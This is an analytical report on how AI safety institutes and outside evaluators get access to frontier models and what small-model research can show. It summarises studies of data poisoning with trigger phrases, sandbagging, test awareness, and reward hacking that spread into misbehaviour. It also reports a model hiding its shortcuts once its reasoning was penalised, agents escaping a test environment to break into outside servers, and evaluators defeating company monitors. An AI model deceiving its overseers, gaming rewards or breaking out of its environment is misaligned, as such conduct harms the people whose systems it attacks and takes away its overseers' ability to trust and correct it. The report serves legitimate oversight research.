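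Developers can reduce many of these risks without refusing access. They can keep the model on their own servers and let testers run their analyses there, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access because the testers can do almost anything except copy the parameters. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, logs of what testers do, staff vetting, and contracts that require testers to delete data and report breaches. For the most sensitive work, testers could work at the developer's offices.

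Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these measures take up staff time. Long tests can also delay a release, and the model may change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer describe the version the public gets. Appointing one person to handle requests from testers would reduce the demand on staff. The delays and outdated results are real drawbacks of testing before release, and a developer in a close race will worry about them more than about theft. Some of the security technology is also still clumsy. Secure enclaves, for example, let testers analyse a model without seeing its secrets, but they currently need everyone involved to be online at the same time.

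### The gaps that would remain

AL2 access for 20 working days, with a large computing budget, would probably prevent most of the false negatives described here. Testers could use a helpful-only model to rule out refusals, run enough long attempts to catch rare successes, and train the model a little to bring out suppressed abilities. None of this requires an institute to have trained a frontier model. White-box access would also let them check whether good behaviour depends on the model recognising a test, although the methods for doing so are still immature.

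Access to a model's training checkpoints would also help institutes find out when it began to recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues could study this in the Olmo models because the developer had published checkpoints from several stages of training. The internal signal was already present after the main training run, became clearer after the first stage of post-training and then stayed about the same. An institute could do similar work with a frontier model's checkpoints, which Charnock and colleagues include even in AL1.

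Finding the cause is harder, because it requires matched training runs. An institute could repeat post-training this way if a developer gave it an early enough checkpoint and the right data. If the cause lay in the main training run, only the developer could repeat that run.

Research on sandbagging has a similar gap. Taylor and colleagues knew which models were sandbagging because their own colleagues had planted the behaviour. With AL2 access, AISI could plant it in a copy of a frontier model and practise on that copy, but AISI still wouldn't know whether sandbagging that arises during ordinary training looks the same or responds to the same fix. An institute that trained its own frontier models would have more chances to find a natural case and trace its origin, but it would then have to show that other developers' models sandbag in the same way.

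## Whether research on small and open models holds for frontier models

Only a developer can repeat a frontier model's main training run, so institutes that study how training shapes a model experiment on much smaller models, or on open-weight models that someone else trained. These experiments are useful for frontier safety only if the results also hold for far more capable systems.

### When a result should carry over

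Small and large language models mostly share the same basic design, called the transformer, and the same two stages of training. A result that depends only on these shared features has a good chance of holding at any size.

The case that a finding holds for frontier models is stronger if researchers have measured the effect at several model sizes. If an effect *y* changes with the computing power *C* used in training as *y* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*, experiments on models of different sizes give an estimate of *b*, the change for each tenfold increase in computing power. Researchers can't estimate *b* from a single model, and even with a good estimate, predictions become less reliable the further they go beyond the range tested.

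Trends measured on small models can also fail to continue in larger ones. Some abilities appear only above a certain size, so a series of small models that all score zero won't show at what size models start to succeed. Developers give frontier models much more post-training than most researchers can afford, and they keep their methods private. A more capable model may also recognise that it is being studied.

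Research on evaluation awareness shows that a trend across model sizes can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that awareness scales predictably with size across 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, but it left out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested this claim on 11 models from three families, and it did not hold. In two of the families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the internal signal of awareness rose and fell with size or was weaker in larger models. A prediction of a frontier model's awareness based on the first trend would therefore have depended heavily on which families the researchers included.

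### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

AISI helped run the matched experiment on biology texts described earlier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data, and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The researchers then tested the models with questions about relatively harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

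The filtered models did much worse on this biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the biology for longer than models trained with any earlier method, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. A few hundred steps are usually enough to restore knowledge that developers have tried to suppress after the main training run.

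AISI didn't do the main training itself. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led the training and the filtering. AISI's Stephen Casper led the attempts to restore the knowledge, which ran on Britain's public Isambard cluster. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips used to develop the filters, and the company Prime Intellect helped when the training cluster had hardware problems.

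There are good reasons to doubt that the protection would be as strong in a frontier model. These models were weak even for their size and had not been trained as assistants. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general science it had learned. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool, which frontier models often have.

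O'Brien and colleagues wanted someone to measure how filtering works at different scales. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports such measurements across a hundredfold range of computing power, for a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better as models grew. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered one on the unwanted subject. This is encouraging, but that model is about a quarter the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result doesn't settle what happens when a model can reason its way to what it was never taught.

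Results may not carry over between subjects either. Two other teams filtered toxic or generally harmful text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

Some frontier developers have said they filter their training data, but none of those O'Brien and colleagues looked at had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. The companies may therefore already have some of the evidence that outside researchers are trying to get from small models.

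### Poisoned data

An attacker could plant documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. A team from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

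They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained every combination three times to check that the results weren't due to chance.

The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If success depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,500 documents, 22 times as many. The team found the same pattern when they planted examples in the data for further training, both with an open-weight model and with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

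This is about as strong as evidence from small models gets, because the result barely changed when the team varied the model size and the amount of data. But they didn't test whether the hidden behaviour would survive realistic post-training, and extra training on clean text slowly weakened a similar behaviour. The study gives good reason to worry about frontier training data, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a finished product.

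Javier Rando, who was affiliated with Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the from-scratch experiments with advice from Anthropic colleagues. AISI's Alexandra Souly ran most of the other experiments, including a set on Baskerville, a publicly funded computer in Birmingham. Hazell says the study was run on Isambard-AI. The paper credits Isambard-AI as well as Baskerville, but it does not identify the machines that trained the 72 models.

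AISI could have run the whole experiment on publicly funded computers. By the earlier rule of thumb, the 72 models needed about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in total, which Isambard-AI could do in about a day and a half at 40 per cent of its capacity. Anthropic's staff contributed skill and labour, but the experiment didn't require a frontier developer's computing budget.

### Persuasion

Researchers who study how models affect people can often test frontier models directly, because participants only need to talk to the models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The models ranged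 from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were at the frontier in early 2025.

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with 1.59 percentage points more persuasion. The figure was 1.83 points among open-weight models that the researchers had post-trained identically. But among models post-trained by their developers, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

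An institute that had tested only the uniform open-weight models would have found a real trend but made poor predictions about frontier models. Among frontier models, differences in post-training, which outsiders can't see, mattered more than size.

Hackenburg and colleagues also directly tested whether a method carries over from open-weight models to the developers' models. They trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasiveness of two open-weight Llama models by 2.32 points on average, but that of the developers' models by only 0.63, about a quarter as much. They suggest that the developers' models may write more uniform replies, leaving less to choose between.

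The companies had already done the expensive main training. The researchers post-trained the open-weight models and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model that picked replies. The work didn't need a state training programme, but it did depend on services that OpenAI could withdraw.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and suggested that AI might therefore come to surpass even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this with a comparison that included four world champion debaters.

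### Repeating a developer's experiment

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack (score well on a task without really doing it) in its real training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. AISI wanted to study why, but didn't have Claude's parameters or the details of Anthropic's post-training. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt the experiment using four open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They did most of the training on Isambard.

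Most of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour varied between models and tests. One model with 7 billion parameters misbehaved 65 per cent of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but no more than 5.5 per cent of the time in the other three tests. The 120-billion-parameter model showed little increase in misbehaviour, and in one set-up it behaved better after the training.

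Golechha and colleagues give several possible reasons. Their models may have been too small, which they couldn't rule out because they could not train models above 500 billion parameters without significant effort. The models may also have memorised the few available ways of cheating instead of learning a general habit. Something in Anthropic's private training might also matter.

AISI's position clearly limited its research here, but the institute could have gotten much further without training a frontier model from scratch. With an early Claude checkpoint and a description of Anthropic's post-training, its staff could have changed one thing at a time.

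Developers often penalise a model during training for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In a preliminary comparison, the team also found that models trained with a larger penalty were more likely to cheat while reasoning as if they were solving the problem honestly, a pattern Anthropic's paper had not described. If this also happens in frontier training, cheating would be harder to catch by reading a model's reasoning. Developers could look for the pattern in their own runs.

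### Fixes found by AI agents

AI agents can now do some of this small-model research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. They worked on open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the model's score to decide what to try next.

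Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. They also helped on tests the agents had never seen, and beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours each but could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is useful evidence, but the largest of those models had only about 30 billion parameters.

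An earlier attempt to move such a method to a production model failed. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. On small Qwen models, their best method recovered 97 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one method, with simple scoring, so the result is weak evidence against the whole approach. Anthropic offers a more worrying explanation, that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

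Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by letting an agent work on the large model itself. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

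The agent was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, so that score is probably inflated. The researchers also did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Still, the two experiments suggest that the procedure for finding a fix carries over to large models better than a particular fix does. An institute could use the procedure on a frontier model if the developer let it train a checkpoint on its own data, which is roughly AL2 access.

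All this depends on a good test for the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to work that is hard to check. Experiments on small models can't show how often this would happen with much more capable AI researchers, but nobody had to train a model to identify the danger.

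### Research that AISI pays others to do

AISI also funds alignment research through *The Alignment Project*, which offers grants of up to £1 million. The fund aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). In Canada, for example, Amii (2026) announced funding for two of its researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, to work on making advanced AI more trustworthy and secure.

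The awards date from early 2026, so it is too soon to judge the fund by its research results. The fund is a cheap way to reach mathematicians and computer scientists who would not join a government department. But few universities can train large models, so grantees who run experiments will often face the same doubts as AISI about whether their results hold for frontier models.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund's total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. The developers would help more with the problem of scale if they also agreed to try the most promising results on their own models. Cummings expected a second round in summer 2026, but AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

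### How far behind the frontier the research is

The four-to-seven-month gap mentioned earlier comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns that these results don't show how far behind open-weight models are in other subjects, or whether they will soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

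A researcher who only needs to run a model or study its internals can therefore use one that is only months behind the frontier, at least in cyber. But the institutes' training experiments used much weaker models. The table compares the computing power used to train some of these models and some well-known large ones. The first two figures come from the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, and the others are estimates that Hackenburg and colleagues used.

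| Model | Operations used in main training |
|---|---|
| Largest model in the poisoning study | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Each *Deep Ignorance* model | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 3 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

Grok 3, from early 2025, used about 20,000 times as much computing power as any model in the poisoning study or *Deep Ignorance*. In the poisoning study, computing power rose about 470-fold from the smallest standard run to the largest, so extending its trend to Grok 3 means extrapolating over a much wider range than the study covered. The persuasion study included the frontier models of its day, so applying its results to them requires no such extrapolation.

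Post-training experiments fall in between. For the persuasion study, AISI staff and outside colleagues post-trained Llama 3.1 405B, which brought their work much closer to the frontier and cost far less than a main training run. The largest model in the reward-hacking study had 120 billion parameters, and AISI could presumably repeat that work on larger models with more computing power and engineering time.

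### Which questions need frontier training

Whether someone has to train a frontier model depends on what the researchers want to change:

- **Nothing in the model.** Mathematical work and experiments on how people respond to AI need no frontier training. For studies of current models' effects on people, ordinary access to the best models is usually enough.
- **The model's behaviour after its main training.** Researchers can develop fixes on open-weight models, but need a frontier checkpoint to find out whether they work there. Questions about how reward hacking spreads into other misbehaviour also need the developer's training tasks and scoring rules, or close copies.
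- **The main training data or method.** Small models can show whether filtering works at all and how its effect changes with size. Confirming the result at the frontier requires a frontier training run.
- **When a new ability or tendency first appears.** If it appears only at the frontier, someone has to train a model that large and save checkpoints along the way. Smaller models can help researchers decide what to look for.

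Even the last two don't require a government to do the training. An institute could measure a trend on small models, publish a prediction for the next frontier model, and ask the developer to test it during a training run it had already planned. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training. Training a matched frontier model without the filter for comparison would be far too expensive, but everyone could at least check the developer's result against the published prediction.

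## What only the developer can see in training, use and internal deployment

Developers learn some important facts about frontier models through accidents in training, customers' behaviour, or their own use of a model before release. Outsiders can't ask a developer to test a prediction that nobody outside the company would think to make.

### Accidents during training

Google described one such accident in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google meant to penalise shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) only in a model's behaviour, but during one training run it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not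 penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Suppose an outside tester had received only the final model from that run. If they had just read its reasoning, they would have seen little talk of shortcuts and might have thought the training had worked. If they had also compared the reasoning with the model's actions, they could have noticed how many shortcuts went unmentioned. But without the training records, they could not have known that the share had tripled or that a misplaced penalty was responsible.

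Anthropic has also had accidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, discusses several from the company's August 2026 report, including one in which a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. We know about these events because the companies noticed and chose to publish them, so there's no good way to estimate how many others there have been.

An institute can gain part of this knowledge through its own experiments. AISI could deliberately penalise an open-weight model's reasoning and measure what happens, much as Golechha and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's experiment on cheating. This could show that the practice is dangerous and how large a penalty makes the model start hiding things, but not whether a particular developer had made this mistake.

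To test how a training change affected a model, an institute needs a list of what the developer changed and when, plus checkpoints from before and after each important change. Its staff could then run the same tests on both checkpoints. Someone still has to decide which of perhaps hundreds of changes look suspicious, and experience of managing training runs would help with this more than with most of AISI's current testing. Staff who used to work for developers could supply much of that experience.

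### How people use a released model

Once a model is public, the developer's logs can reveal failures too rare for testers to find. If a safeguard fails once in every million conversations, a tester who simulates 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A developer with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 failures a day in its logs, although its monitors might not recognise them.

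AISI has also tried to learn about use by asking people directly. In a survey of roughly 2,000 people in the UK for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, about a third said they had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, and 4 per cent said they did so daily. A survey can cover every company's products, and no company can stop AISI from publishing the results. But people forget what they did, and someone who used a chatbot to plan a fraud is unlikely to admit it. AISI also can't learn from the answers which safeguard was running at the time or whether it worked.

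Incident reports can be very detailed, but they cover only what someone noticed and chose to disclose. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found those records in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

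Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for closer review by Claude, and the company found no further incidents as serious. Anthropic had gone some seven months without knowing about the original incident in its own logs, so an incident-reporting system would have missed it too, however honest the company was. Preparing evidence for an outsider led to the discovery, and this benefit of outside scrutiny doesn't depend on the outsider's skill.

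Simulated deployments are AISI's best substitute for real ones when it knows what situation to build. After its July incident, it could rerun the test repeatedly and vary the details, which a developer can't do with real customers. But a simulation covers only situations that someone has thought of, and a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. Simulations are also a poor way to learn what people use a model for. Kalkar and colleagues note that the same model might draft emails for one customer and screen job applicants for another, and warn against applying a finding from one setting to the other.

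Developers' data also have gaps. A company can see that someone asked for help with a phishing email, but usually not whether anyone lost money. Police forces, hospitals and regulators are more likely to know about the harm, and a state body can ask them. The most informative study would probably link the two kinds of data, which would require the developer and the state body to work together.

An institute could start with totals for each kind of harm: how many requests the filters blocked, how many of those were innocent, and how many dangerous answers the company later found the filters had missed. For most purposes, it wouldn't need to read millions of private conversations, but it should still check a sample, because Anthropic's first search shows that a company can miscount in good faith.

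### Models at work inside the company

Before the public sees a model, the developer's staff may use it for months to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Pre-deployment evaluation can come too late for risks that arise during internal use.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint before release could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development. I think the argument is right, though it suited Apollo, which was preparing to work inside companies as an evaluator.

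Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

- Training did not reward it for subverting its developers' controls.
- Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
- It never tried to during internal use.
- If it reasoned about doing so, the developer would notice.

An outsider with good access to the model can test the second claim and part of the fourth. The first depends on training records and the third on internal logs, so more time with the finished model wouldn't settle either.

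METR has gone further into this private evidence than any other outside group whose findings are public. In October 2026, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

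The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An institute that relied on the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. This is only one case, but it is worrying that the omitted examples were unfavourable to Anthropic.

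Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research also differed, though by less. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, which is practically 2, but readers of the public version would probably have assumed a figure further below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

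METR has also tested internal monitoring directly. Its *Updates* describes how one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Later, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring and found more. METR's staff found flaws that the developers had missed, even though METR doesn't train frontier models.

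### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators within every frontier developer and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

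Anthropic has moved faster. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access. It wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

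The first large product was an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a subject that AISI's directors raised in their November letter to the prime minister. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Even with such good access, their estimate was very uncertain. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. When they included other developers' models in the main measurement, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

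OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Each assessor gets what OpenAI thinks its project needs, whereas an employee can often follow up something unexpected. METR, for instance, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using that run's checkpoints and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within those limits.

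Apollo's project is closer to what an institute would need. Six people will spend four months on its four claims, with access to training data and records of interventions during training. If OpenAI had an accident like Google's, this team might find it. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

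Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, an evaluator in this position, is not. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would often treat such ties as a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei had cited supervisors placed inside banks as a precedent, but a bank can't end its supervisor's visit when it dislikes the findings.

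### What evaluators may publish

The terms of the October misalignment review allowed Anthropic to block publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the newer arrangement. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove confidential information.

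METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. This is better than publishing nothing, but readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, and no second team can check it without the same access. METR's stronger right to publish led to more redaction, probably because METR had seen so much more.

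OpenAI's terms also restrict what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees. It also gives the company considerable control over knowledge that its staff have not written down. For example, an engineer might tell an evaluator that the team had stopped trusting a monitor, but there may be no document to prove it.

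### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October and said the company accused them of giving confidential material to an outside safety group. In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information.

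OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave few details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

Korbak's account is the most relevant to outside evaluation. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired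 the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, since a company can invite an evaluator in and still forbid staff from sharing certain things. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more harshly because the subject was embarrassing. Either way, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong will probably be more careful with the next evaluator. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was already discouraging open disagreement about safety.

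It would help if, before an assessment starts, the company gave its staff a written list of what they may discuss and promised not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions truthfully within those limits. The list would also protect the company's legitimate secrets better than leaving each researcher to guess.

### An institute in METR's place

METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. AISI has the resources for several projects of that size. Its testers already work on developers' internal monitors, and it could hire people with any other skills it needed. But Anthropic gave METR permission to look inside the company, and AISI mostly lacks that access.

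Officials given the same permission might learn less, because employees may speak more freely to a non-profit whose staff they know than to a government that might later regulate them. But an institute's staff would depend less on the industry's social circle, and its government could give them authority that METR will never have. Bills in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside companies.

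An institute could also learn a good deal without sending anyone to the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a shortened report but give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. METR says it already has a partnership with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. If developers agreed to let METR share its complete reports with the institutes, officials could check whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions.

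Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from an institute that has no frontier model and can store secrets securely. If the institute started training frontier models, Anthropic would have the same reason to keep the evidence from it as from any other competitor.

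## Whether access lasts under voluntary agreements and legal powers

A developer that shares its models voluntarily can stop sharing them. In autumn 2026, AISI lost access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic after the White House asked the companies to withhold them from British testers. AISI regained access only after the White House changed its position.

### What the agreements promise

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. By May 2026 officials had renegotiated both agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in the Axios article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the partnerships as ongoing under "updated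 MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). An MOU normally records what two parties intend to do, and neither can sue the other for failing to do it.

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, and joint research. According to NIST, experts from across government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. Developers don't appear to have to supply versions with weaker safeguards, since officials wrote only that they do so "frequently".

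In a research memorandum with AISI announced in December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas for joint research on topics such as monitoring a model's reasoning. The two also plan to publish together. The agreement is useful, but it doesn't give AISI the right to test every new model before release.

The public descriptions of these deals leave out most of what would matter in a dispute. NIST announced CAISI's agreements without releasing their texts, so outsiders don't know how many days the testers get, what they must keep confidential, whether a company can block a finding, or how much notice it must give before withdrawing. Outsiders know more about the terms of METR's and Apollo Research's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, including who may redact what. Public bodies have less excuse for keeping such terms secret, since taxpayers fund them and ministers rely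 on their findings.

Better exit terms might not help much, because a company could comply with every clause of a typical memorandum and still hand over a model a few days before launch, too late for more than routine tests. The looser promise that developers made at Bletchley Park was in doubt within a year, as Computer Weekly reported in 2024.

### How a voluntary review became hard to refuse

In spring 2026 the White House began planning its own review of advanced models. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on a coming executive order that would let intelligence and other agencies review the models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that officials then argued for weeks over how restrictive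 and how mandatory the review should be.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had 60 days to write a framework defining which models qualified, and that developers would submit those models "up to 30 days" before release. Thirty days is just long enough to include the 20 working days considered appropriate under the EU's code. But the wording seems to make 30 days a maximum, so a company could presumably submit a model only three days before release. The order also ruled out any mandatory licence or permit.

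Within weeks the process hardly seemed voluntary. The June export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and the government lifted the controls after working with the company on the models' security. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

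Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI went along with it and released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that the company's executives pointed out that the voluntary framework did not exist yet. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for which partners could use their most capable models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

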